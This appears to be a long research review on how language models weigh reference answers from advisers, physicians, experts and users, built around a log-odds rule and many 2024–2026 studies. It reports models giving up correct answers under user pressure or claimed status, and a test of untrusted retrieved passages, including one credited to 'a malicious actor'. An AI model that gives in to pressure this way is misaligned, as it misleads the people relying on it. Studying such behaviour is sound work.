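Suppose a model assigns 75% probability to one of two answers, and a source with 70% accuracy gives the other. The model's log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10, and the source's are ln(7/3), or 0.85. The difference is 0.25, so the model should keep its answer but lower its probability to about 56%. If the source had given the same answer, the log-odds would add up to 1.95, and the probability would be 87.5%.

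With two options, the model should switch to the supplied answer only if the source is more likely to be right than the model is. A source that is right half the time should have no effect, and one that is right less often should make the model less likely to choose the supplied answer.

A source of a given accuracy carries more weight when there are more options. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so 70% accuracy is further above chance than it would be with fewer options. If the model is 75% sure of one option and spreads the rest evenly, a different answer from the 70% source lowers its confidence in its own answer to 50% and raises its confidence in the supplied one from 8% to 39%.

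### When the model and the source share errors

Independence often fails, for example when a classifier and a language model learned from similar text. Take all the two-option questions on which the model is 75% sure and the source is right 70% of the time. With independent errors, both are wrong on 25% × 30%, or 7.5%, of these questions. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the share is higher:

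| Both wrong | Model right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5% (independent) | 56% | 87.5% |
| 15% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 67% | 76% |

Shared errors make agreement between the model and the source less informative. At 20%, the source's agreement raises the model's confidence by barely a percentage point. When the two disagree, shared errors make the more accurate one more likely to be right, so the model should still keep its answer here.

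### The change-of-mind study

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models depart from this rule. They asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model got about 75% of the questions right.

A second prompt then gave the answer of another language model, along with its accuracy on these questions. This adviser did not exist, so the experimenters could choose its answers. They varied three things:

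- The adviser agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out.
- Its stated accuracy was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.
- The model's own first answer was visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx".

Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. Kumaran and colleagues measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. They could then calculate how confident an ideal Bayesian reader would be after the advice on each question.

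#### Attachment to a first answer

When the adviser's answer was blanked out, Gemma had no new information, so its confidence in its first answer should have stayed the same. It stayed the same when that answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma's confidence in it ended up about 21 points too high on average, and Gemma never changed its answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

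Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and inserted a wrong answer as its earlier reply. Gemma changed these inserted answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own, so its answers still depended on the question.

In another control, the prompt credited the visible answer to a different language model of similar size. Showing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it (33.2% of the time when it was visible, 31.3% when it was hidden). This suggests that Gemma gives more weight to its own answers, not just to any answer already in the conversation. But the prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may itself have reduced the answer's weight.

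*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the ownership explanation. Six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The same effect could also help explain why Kim's models missed more of the classifier's corrections when the prompt included their own earlier diagnosis.

#### Overreaction to contradiction

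The other finding was that contrary advice lowered Gemma's confidence too much. With the first answer hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. Agreeing advice raised it 1.10 times as far as prescribed. The larger Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the same contrast. OpenAI's o1-preview could not be compared this way because its probabilities were not available.

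| | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer visible | Change in confidence relative to ideal, disagreement | Same, agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

A model should often switch to the answer of an adviser that is right 90% or 100% of the time, so the switching rates after contrary advice don't prove an overreaction. The ratios are hard to interpret when the ideal change is close to zero. A clearer measure is how confident Gemma 3 12B had to be before it kept its hidden first answer at least half the time. This threshold was 77% for an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, 92% for one with 60%, and 96% for one with 70%. Under the rule, it would equal the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma was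 75% sure, it would therefore usually have abandoned its answer if the 70% adviser disagreed, or even if the 50% adviser did, whose advice was no better than a coin toss. Under the rule, it should have kept its answer in both cases.

The two biases can cancel out. When Gemma 3 27B saw its first answer together with contrary advice, its average confidence was within one point of the ideal. Someone who tested only this condition might have concluded that the model weighed advice almost perfectly. GPT-4o's overreaction was stronger than its attachment, so its confidence was 25 points too low.

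The prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, which suggests shared errors, while the ideal assumes independent ones. In the table above, raising shared errors from 7.5% to 15% reduces the ideal loss of confidence after disagreement from 19 points to 15, and the ideal gain after agreement from 12.5 points to 5. By that standard, the models may have overreacted to agreement as well as to disagreement.

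These models are now old. In Kim's recent results on the simulated chemical plant, several models rejected most of the classifier's corrections, so not all models overreact to contradiction.

### Does a stated accuracy change the weight?

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, so it did use the number. The lowest accuracy they stated was 50%, which is chance with two options. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested stated accuracies down to 0% in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*

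The experiments used four-option exam questions and two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The prompt reported the answer of an independent predictor, described as having accuracy s and choosing at random among the three wrong options when it erred. Given that description, the log-odds of the supplied answer should change by ln(3s/(1 − s)), which is zero at 25% accuracy and negative below that.

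Each model received the same 200 questions and supplied answers at every stated accuracy. When the prompt left these answers out, both models still chose them 49% of the time. The follow rate below is the share of responses that gave the supplied answer.

| Stated accuracy | Ideal change in log-odds | Qwen's change | Qwen's follow rate | Gemma's change | Gemma's follow rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
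| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | 79.1% | +1.72 | 73.2% |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | 83.5% | +1.52 | 70.8% |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | 84.6% | +1.59 | 71.8% |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | 89.5% | +1.68 | 73.0% |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | 93.6% | +1.91 | 75.3% |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | 96.0% | +2.10 | 77.7% |

Both models became much more likely to choose an answer when the prompt attributed it to a source that is never right, even though that should have ruled the answer out. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds of choosing the source's answer by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen gave about the right weight to a source with a stated accuracy of 95% and far too much to a poor one. Gemma gave nearly the same weight to every source, which was too much for the poor ones and too little for the good ones.

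The models could move away from an option when the prompt rejected it directly. Saying that a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option lowered that option's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer from a low accuracy figure that an option was likely wrong.

Larger models can also misjudge a source's reliability. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a source's estimate of how often a coin lands heads and told them the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. They then showed the models new tosses. An ideal reader gives the estimate less weight if the source is less reliable, and drops it once the tosses contradict it. Of six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both.

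The weight also depended on the question. When Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's answer stayed at the source's estimate even after sixteen new tosses. When they asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, its answer changed. In the other five models, the same change of question reduced the estimate's weight by a factor of 3 to 29.

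Writing out the calculation may help models weigh evidence correctly. In a related test without a source, Li and colleagues gave models 64 earlier coin tosses, either as a list or as totals, and measured how many new tosses it took to offset them. Nine open-weight models that answered directly treated the totals as worth from 9 to 151 new tosses. When three of them reasoned first, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses, and they treated the 64 earlier tosses as worth 58 to 67 new ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave the earlier tosses close to the correct weight. But the coin task supplies all the numbers, while a model weighing a reference answer also has to judge its own chance of being right. Guo's small models reasoned before answering and still misjudged the source.

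### Caveats without a number

Many caveats give no accuracy figure. "The classifier is sometimes wrong" is true of every imperfect source, so it gives no value for s in the log-odds rule. At most, it suggests that the source is less reliable than the model would otherwise assume.

Direct tests of such caveats seem to be rare. Guo and colleagues came close by putting a suggested answer inside a passage that looked like a retrieved web page. In one version, they added a one-sentence warning that the passage was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. With the warning, the increase in log-odds for an answer credited to a professor fell from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma.

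Suppose Qwen would choose an option 10% of the time on its own. Without the warning, the increase of 3.67 raises that probability to about 81%. With the warning, the increase of 1.71 raises it to about 38%. The warning removes more than half of the effect, but Qwen still chooses the option almost four times as often as it would on its own.

Guo and colleagues also attributed a suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average log-odds still rose by 0.44 in both models, although many individual questions shifted the other way. In some of the reasoning they examined, the models treated the suggestion as an instruction to follow, while in other cases the models rejected it because of the actor's stated intent.

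A blunt warning may reduce the weight given to a supplied answer more than a low accuracy figure does, at least in Gemma. The warning lowered Gemma's log-odds by about 1.5, while cutting the stated accuracy from 95% to 5% lowered them by 0.4. In Qwen, the warning lowered them by 1.0 or 2.0, depending on who gave the answer, and the cut in stated accuracy lowered them by 1.5. The two tests used different prompts and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would attach a mild caveat, a strong warning and an accuracy figure to the same answers.

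The warning test also couldn't measure how often the warning made the models reject correct answers along with wrong ones, because all of Gemma's suggested answers and 188 of Qwen's 200 were wrong. A warning can have that effect, as Kim's instruction not to defer automatically to either source did.

A prompt can also express doubt by hedging the answer itself. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested about 66,000 expressions of belief and found that weakly hedged statements were among the least persuasive to models. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which accuracy varied by up to 80% depending on the markers of certainty in the prompt, and fell when those markers expressed high certainty. Neither result shows whether a hedge makes a model better at telling right reference answers from wrong ones.

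### Combining the answers outside the prompt

If a model doesn't give a reference answer the right weight, a program can do the weighting instead. The program collects the model's answer and confidence without showing the model the reference, then combines them with the source's answer using a formula such as the log-odds rule. For one model and one source on a two-option question, this rule chooses the answer from whichever is more likely to be right.

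Suppose the model is confident on half of the questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 55% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 75%. A source that is right 70% of the time in both groups is less accurate overall, but using its answers only where the model is uncertain raises accuracy to (95 + 70)/2 = 82.5%.

For this to work, the program needs the source's accuracy on comparable questions, or a reliable confidence score for each answer, such as one from a well-calibrated classifier. It also needs a reliable confidence score from the model. Gemma 3 12B's raw probabilities were too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues corrected them using 40,000 separate questions.

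Models have usable information about their own chances of answering correctly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that confidence measured beforehand predicted when models would decline to answer. Gemma 3 27B declined less often when they artificially raised its internal confidence signal and more often when they lowered it.

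#### Fusing scores from court cases

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works at a legal-AI company, tested several formulas for predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 scored each paragraph of a case's facts, and a program combined the scores. The program combined many judgments from one model rather than a model's answer with a source's, but the same rule applies.

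One case shows how the rule can go wrong. Claude gave the case's nine paragraphs scores from 0.56 to 0.97, all pointing toward a violation, and put the overall probability at 70%. The court had found a violation. The rule started from the rate of violations in the training data, 89.8%, and counted any paragraph that scored below this as evidence against a violation. It then multiplied the nine paragraphs' odds together as if they were independent, which gave a probability of 12%.

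Saka's correction for overlapping evidence divides each paragraph's contribution to the log-odds by the square root of the number of paragraphs, here 3. This gave 69%, and a plain average of the scores gave 79%, also on the correct side. On a balanced sample of 200 cases, none of the formulas ranked cases better than GPT-5.5's own overall probability.

Saka then used labelled cases to set thresholds for deciding a case automatically or sending it to a person. With the combined scores, the system sent about 87% of its errors for review, compared with 68% when it used the language model's overall probability. It also decided only 21% of cases automatically, down from 51–59%.

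The higher catch rate overstates the improvement because there were more errors to catch. Saka's figures imply that the combined scores would have been wrong on about 34–35% of cases, compared with 23% for the language models alone. Fewer errors got through overall, but mainly because the system decided so few cases automatically. Among those cases, the error rate rose from about 12–14% to 20–22%.

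Saka got better results after recalibrating the scores and setting separate thresholds for the two outcomes. In a test on 1,000 cases that used a simple word-frequency classifier instead of the language model, 96.8% of the automatic decisions were correct, but they covered only 14% of cases. Always predicting a violation would have been right on 89.8% of all cases. This approach needs the right base rate, an estimate of how much the evidence overlaps, and enough labelled cases of each outcome to set the thresholds.

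#### Estimating trust without an answer key

Often nobody knows the source's accuracy because there are no labelled answers. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate it for causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables affect which others. Three statistical algorithms each classify every pair of variables, and the program accepts the result where all three agree. On the largest dataset, they agreed on 96.6% of pairs and were right on 99.6% of those.

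The program uses these agreed verdicts as a substitute answer key. It asks the language model about 30 of the pairs and measures how often it gives the same verdict. It estimates each algorithm's accuracy by comparing it with the majority of the others. If the language model's estimated accuracy is a and the algorithms' is b, the language model's share of the vote on disputed pairs is

(a − 0.5)³ / [(a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³]

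with any accuracy below 50% counted as 50%. A language model with 80% accuracy gets 77% of the vote against algorithms with 70%. Weights proportional to log-odds would give it 62%, so the cube favours the more accurate side more strongly. The program calculates separate weights for whether a link exists and for its direction, since a model may be better at one than the other.

On the largest dataset, this method's graph needed 28 corrections to match the true one, compared with 40 for the best single algorithm and 69 for the best competing method that used a language model. On that dataset and one other, letting the language model decide every disputed pair was worse than a simple majority vote of the algorithms, so the weighting mattered.

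The method can be used without knowing anyone's accuracy in advance, but it requires several algorithms that usually agree because they are correct. Any error they share ends up in the substitute answer key. The method also assumes that the language model is as accurate on pairs where the algorithms disagree as on pairs where they agree, which are probably easier.

A program that isn't told how accurate a source is can estimate the source's reliability if it later learns which answers were correct. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) does this for each adviser, using feedback on that adviser's earlier answers. As the experimenters gave six advisers more misleading information, both the advisers' actual accuracy and the estimates fell.

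## Who is said to have given the answer, and which example dialogues come first

Most prompts name the source of a reference answer, such as a physician or another language model, but give no accuracy figure, so the model has to judge how much to rely on the answer. Some prompts also contain example dialogues in which the source gives an answer and the assistant accepts or rejects it. In one experiment with such dialogues, a model's accuracy fell as the source became more accurate.

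### A simulated physician

Sayin, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Meditron, a model trained on medical text. All three are long obsolete, so the results are historical, but they clearly show how examples can change how a model uses a reference answer.

Each of the 445 test questions asked for a yes or no answer about a published medical study, and each prompt included text from the study's abstract. The instructions told the model that the user was a physician who would give an answer, which the model should "validate or challenge". No real physicians took part. The experimenters chose the answers so that the physician was always right, always wrong, always said yes, always said no, or was right at a fixed rate between 70% and 95%. Example dialogues came before the question, in one of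 four orders.

The table gives the models' accuracy in percent. "Alone" means that neither the question nor the examples contained a physician's answer.

| Model, order | Alone | Always right | Always wrong | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Right 70% | Right 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, 1 | 84 | 43 | 95 | 75 | 64 | 58 | 46 |
| Mistral, 2 | 84 | 70 | 85 | 80 | 74 | 74 | 71 |
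| Mistral, 3 | 84 | 47 | 95 | 77 | 65 | 61 | 49 |
| Mistral, 4 | 84 | 66 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 73 | 67 |
| Llama 2, 1 | 80 | 84 | 57 | 70 | 71 | 75 | 82 |
| Llama 2, 2 | 81 | 96 | 14 | 71 | 40 | 71 | 92 |
| Llama 2, 3 | 79 | 91 | 19 | 70 | 40 | 69 | 87 |
| Llama 2, 4 | 79 | 83 | 52 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 81 |
| Meditron, 1 | 81 | 22 | 79 | 38 | 62 | 40 | 24 |
| Meditron, 2 | 83 | 97 | 7 | 66 | 38 | 70 | 92 |
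| Meditron, 3 | 85 | 54 | 51 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 53 |
| Meditron, 4 | 84 | 85 | 37 | 62 | 60 | 71 | 82 |

With the first order of examples, Mistral scored 84% alone, 58% with a physician who was right 70% of the time, and 46% with one who was right 95% of the time. The accuracy identity explains the drop. Mistral scored 43% when the physician was always right and 95% when the physician was always wrong, so the expected scores are

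0.70 × 43 + 0.30 × 95 = 58.6

0.95 × 43 + 0.05 × 95 = 45.6

Both are within a point of the measured scores. The same calculation comes within two points for every model and order in the table.

On a yes/no question, rejecting the physician's answer means giving the opposite one, so Mistral contradicted the physician on 57% of the questions when the physician was right and 95% when the physician was wrong. Without seeing the physician's answers, Mistral would have agreed with 84% of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones. Seeing them lowered these rates to 43% and 5%. Becoming less likely to give an answer because the physician gave it would make sense only if the physician were usually wrong. When the physician was more accurate, more of the answers Mistral contradicted were right.

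Sayin and colleagues highlight a more favourable result. When the physician always said no, and was therefore right on 38% of the questions, Mistral scored up to 74%, which is 36 points better than the physician but 10 points worse than Mistral alone. None of the 72 combinations of model, order and physician accuracy from 70% to 95% scored higher than both the physician and the model alone.

### How the examples taught the models to disagree

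The study's appendix contains four example dialogues that include a physician's answer. The correct answer is yes in two and no in the other two. In each pair, the assistant agrees with the physician once and contradicts the physician once. In one dialogue, the abstract describes a trial in which vitamin C reduced a pain syndrome after wrist fractures. The physician answers that vitamin C can't prevent the syndrome, and the assistant replies that it can.

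Sayin and colleagues wrote the dialogues so that the assistant is always right, which makes the physician right in two cases out of four. Mistral seems to have imitated the assistant's disagreement rather than used the examples to estimate how often the physician is right. If it had used them that way, it would have ignored the physician's answers, and its accuracy would have stayed near 84% whatever the physician said.

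The order of the examples had the largest effect on Meditron. When the physician was right 95% of the time, Meditron scored 24% with the first order and 92% with the second. The instructions and test questions were the same, so the physician's status can't explain the difference. Sayin and colleagues attribute it to Meditron appearing to give the most weight to the last examples in the prompt. If so, the first and third orders presumably ended with examples in which the assistant contradicted the physician.

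But the last examples don't explain all three models' behaviour. Llama 2 accepted 86% of wrong answers with the second order and 81% with the third, but only 43% and 48% with the first and fourth. Mistral leaned toward contradicting the physician with every order, although less with the second and fourth. The instruction to "validate or challenge" may have contributed to this, since it appeared in all four versions but not in the prompt without a physician. Sayin and colleagues did not report a version with the instruction but no examples, which would have separated the instruction's effect from that of the examples.

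Sayin and colleagues also tested 70-billion-parameter versions of the models, but the results are probably faulty. Three models scored within a point of one another in every condition, and when the prompt contained no physician's answer, all three scored far below the small models. The researchers note that the nearly identical scores need investigation.

### When the physician also gives an explanation

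In another condition, the physician explained each answer. GPT-4 wrote two explanations for each question in advance, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The example dialogues also contained explanations. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy when the physician was always right, then when the physician was always wrong.

| Order | Mistral | Llama 2 | Meditron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
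| 1 | 96 / 56 | 97 / 0 | 46 / 99 |
| 2 | 95 / 50 | 99 / 0 | 89 / 30 |
| 3 | 87 / 60 | 99 / 2 | 2 / 93 |
| 4 | 95 / 51 | 98 / 5 | 100 / 4 |

Llama 2 gave the physician's answer at least 97% of the time when that answer was right and at least 95% of the time when it was wrong. With the first order of example dialogues, its accuracy when the physician was wrong fell from 57% without explanations to zero with them. When the physician always said yes or always said no, Llama 2's accuracy was within three percentage points of the physician's.

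The explanations affected Mistral differently, and it stopped contradicting most right answers. With the first order, the identity gives 84% for a physician who is right 70% of the time and 94% for one who is right 95% of the time. Without explanations, Sayin and colleagues measured 58% and 46%. They did not run these combinations with explanations, so the 84% and 94% assume that Mistral would treat right and wrong explanations as it did in the separate tests.

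Mistral may also have recognised the wrong explanations from their style. Sayin and colleagues generated them by asking GPT-4 to make clear that its answers were hypothetical, and the sample explanation they gave it to follow includes the phrase "while not supported by the data". A physician who believed a wrong answer would be unlikely to write that. Llama 2 accepted the wrong answers anyway.

Meditron still depended mainly on the examples. When the physician was always right and always gave an explanation, Meditron scored 2% with the third order of examples and 100% with the fourth.

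Newer models given a clinician's reasoning, without example dialogues of this kind, generally shift their answers toward the clinician's. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They told the models to do their own analysis and list possible diagnoses. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than they did alone. When the clinician's list omitted it, the models included it 5.4 points less often. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain could be simple copying.

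The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings, and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling three models that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading lists and preserved the benefit of good ones. Their test covered both kinds of list, whereas almost all the answers in Guo's warning test were wrong.

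### The status of the source

The physician in Sayin's prompts was both an expert and the user, and the examples showed the models how to respond. The four versions of the prompt differed only in the order of the examples, so the experiment can't measure how much weight the models gave to the physician's expertise or to the opinion being the user's. The effect of status is easier to isolate when the prompt attributes an answer to different third parties and contains no examples.

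In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) varied who was said to have answered 308 five-option medical questions. The prompt stated that a medical student, resident, attending physician or specialist had diagnosed the case and selected a given option. Each table cell shows the model's accuracy when the supplied answer was right, then when it was wrong.

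| Source | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.8 |
| Medical student | 68.2 / 70.2 | 75.6 / 74.1 | 76.6 / 79.4 |
| Resident | 68.8 / 68.7 | 77.6 / 72.2 | 83.1 / 81.7 |
| Attending physician | 73.3 / 69.1 | 80.8 / 71.1 | 85.7 / 80.2 |
| Specialist | 81.5 / 64.9 | 80.2 / 70.9 | 89.6 / 74.9 |

All three models were more accurate when given a specialist's right answer and less accurate when given a specialist's wrong one. By the identity, answers from specialists who were right more than about 39% to 44% of the time would make the models more accurate than they are alone.

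GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower with a medical student's answer than without one, even when the student was right. If this holds up, a student's answer would lower their accuracy however often the student was right. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly rank themselves above students and below specialists. That would explain why the models ignore a student's answer, but not why a correct one makes them less accurate. The losses are weaker evidence than the gains from specialists' answers, because they amount to about 10 questions for GPT-4o and 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.

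Other labels also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-4o switched to a differing answer 6.6% of the time when the physician worked at a leading academic hospital and 2.8% when the physician worked at a rural one. It switched 6.4% of the time for a physician from the United States and 4.3% for one from Cameroon. Even if such labels were weakly related to accuracy in general, they are not evidence about the particular case.

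A claimed track record had a larger effect. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that in nine previous cases the physician had always been right and GPT-4o had always been wrong. GPT-4o then accepted 59.1% of the available corrections, compared with 22.7% when the prompt gave no record. It also abandoned 12.0% of its right answers, up from 3.1%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of corrections accepted rose from 32.2% to 69.5%, and the share of right answers abandoned rose from 1.6% to 11.1%. Because the prompt made claims about both records, part of the effect may come from telling the model that it had performed badly.

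### Human experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) attributed identical answers to friends, human experts or other language models. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes/no items from each of three datasets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. In a typical prompt, they told the model that nine experts had all answered no, then asked for a one-word answer. The supplied answer was right half the time.

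With nine sources, the models gave a wrong supplied answer this often:

| Task | Human experts | Other language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The rates for friends were within about two points of those for other language models, so the models gave extra weight to experts, not to humans in general. Bajaj and Tiganj did not test an expert AI system, so comparing human experts with other models does not separate the effect of being human from the effect of expertise.

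They call following a wrong answer "harmful conformity", but the models had no information showing that the supplied answers were right only half the time. If nine experts were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, a unanimous answer would be right about 97% of the time, so following it would usually be sensible.

The log-odds rule can be used to roughly estimate the weight each label received. On reading questions where the supplied answer was wrong, attributing that answer to nine experts shifted Llama 3.3's log-odds toward it by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine other models and 2.31 for nine friends. Nine independent sources would justify these shifts if each source were right 71%, 60% and 56% of the time, respectively. Llama's raw probabilities may be too extreme, so the ranking of the labels is more reliable than the exact percentages.

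A second experiment gave models two conflicting answers, one from a human and one from another language model. The models rarely changed their original answer. When they did, 81% to 95% of the changes were toward the human's answer if the human was an expert, depending on the task, but only 28% to 40% were if the human was a friend. A friend's opinion therefore carried somewhat less weight than another model's.

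Whether models favor people or machines also depends on how experimenters measure the preference. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain algorithm and an "expert algorithm" more, so expertise mattered here too.

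Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten past predictions from each source, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one source. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better source in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so the models should have bet on each equally often. But when predicting student performance, they chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time. This bias did not appear when both sources were algorithms with neutral names.

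In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. On average, the difference in stated trust had almost disappeared, and the models had become much better at betting on the stronger source. Their bets still slightly favored algorithms, but this preference was only borderline statistically significant. A general claim that language models trust humans more, or machines more, is therefore unlikely to hold for long.

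### Deference to the user

A user's opinion can influence a model because the user seems knowledgeable or because the model is sycophantic. Shapira's comparison of a credible outside source with a user, described earlier, suggests that recent models don't simply favour the user. Another way to separate the two explanations is to keep the user's claim the same and change only what the model is told about the user.

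Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on 500 medical questions with five open-weight models. The user was presented as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson and made a false claim. When the user challenged a model's correct answer, the models gave in 9.0% of the time to physicians, 8.2% to medical students, 5.8% to nurses and 5.1% to laypeople. The claimed role clearly mattered, but its effect didn't follow the order of clinical experience. Mistral Small gave in to students more often than to physicians, 13.1% against 8.5%.

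In half of the trials, the system prompt also contained the verified answer. The models adopted the user's false claim in 6.3% of follow-up challenges with the verified answer and 7.8% without it. These raw rates probably understate the benefit of supplying the answer, because Ping and colleagues counted only challenges to correct first answers, and a model with the verified answer can get harder questions right at first. After they adjusted for differences between questions and models, the odds of adopting the false claim were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer.

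Claiming a professional title doesn't always make a user more likely to change a model's answer. Zhu and colleagues had a user challenge GPT-4o's right answers in the same words for ten turns. The user never named an alternative, whereas every user in Ping's experiment put forward a specific claim. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 22.7% of cases when the user disagreed without claiming a title, but in only 9.7% when the user claimed to be a physician and 8.3% when the user claimed to be a senior physician. The wording also differed, because the version without a title stated the disagreement twice.

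#### Changing the model's estimate of the user

A user who states a profession also changes the text of the prompt. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes an experiment that kept the text the same and changed the internal estimate of the user's education in Llama-2-13b-chat, another old model. Earlier research had found that a simple linear detector could read this estimate from the model's internal activity. Adding a vector along the direction this detector uses makes the model process the conversation as if the user were more educated, and subtracting it does the reverse.

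In each of 1,000 conversations, Llama had correctly solved a grade-school arithmetic problem. The user then insisted on a wrong number without giving a reason. In a second test, Llama had been wrong and the user supplied the right number.

| Internal estimate | Accepts a wrong number | Accepts a right number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 62% | 86% |
| More educated | 97% | 99.5% |
| Less educated | 39% | 64% |
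| Random change of equal size | no change | 85% |

The random change had almost no effect, so disturbing the model's activity was not enough to cause the difference. The direction for education might still overlap with other traits, such as income. The push may also have been much stronger than anything a user's writing would produce, so the percentages don't show how much an educated writing style would matter in practice.

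A commenter on the experiment argued that a model should consider whether a user is likely to know better. That fits the log-odds rule and is reasonable when the model can't check the answer. But Llama could have redone the arithmetic, and its replies were shortest in the condition where it gave in most often. By default, it accepted correct numbers 24 points more often than incorrect ones. When it processed the user as educated, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, so whether the user was right hardly affected its answer.

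## Adding reasons for the supplied answer

When Sayin's simulated physician explained each answer, Llama 2 followed almost all of its answers, whether right or wrong. The explanations made the physician more persuasive, but whether they would make Llama 2 more accurate depends on how often the physician is right. Studies therefore need to measure how explanations affect accuracy separately from how they affect the rate at which a model follows the supplied answers.

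Suppose a rationale makes a model accept both right and wrong reference answers 10 percentage points more often on two-option questions. By the accuracy identity, accuracy rises by 8 points if the source is right 90% of the time, stays the same if it is right 50% of the time, and falls by 4 points if it is right 30% of the time.

### Advocates and judges

Anagnostidis and Bulian ran an early test in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. One model, the advocate, recommended an answer to a multiple-choice question, and another, the judge, chose the final answer. Llama 2 70B was the advocate, and the judges were Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and Falcon 40B. The test used up to 200 questions from each of eight datasets, which covered common sense, factual knowledge and reading comprehension.

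The advocate argued for every option in turn, and on three datasets it had supporting material that the judge lacked, such as part of the relevant article. The judge then read the question and one recommendation, with or without its explanation. Anagnostidis and Bulian took the option letter with the highest probability as the judge's answer, so in the basic version the judge wrote no reasoning.

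For n questions, where question i has kᵢ options, their measure is

influence = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ 1[the judge picks option j when the advocate recommends option j]

The bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The published formula omits the division by kᵢ, but the published values all lie between 0 and 1, so they must be averages. A judge that ignored the advocate would pick the same option every time and match one of the kᵢ recommendations, so its influence score would be 0.25 on a four-option question and roughly 0.3 across these datasets. A judge that always followed the advocate's recommendation would score 1.

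| Judge | Bare recommendation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Mixtral | 0.922 | 0.885 |
| Falcon | 0.797 | 0.845 |

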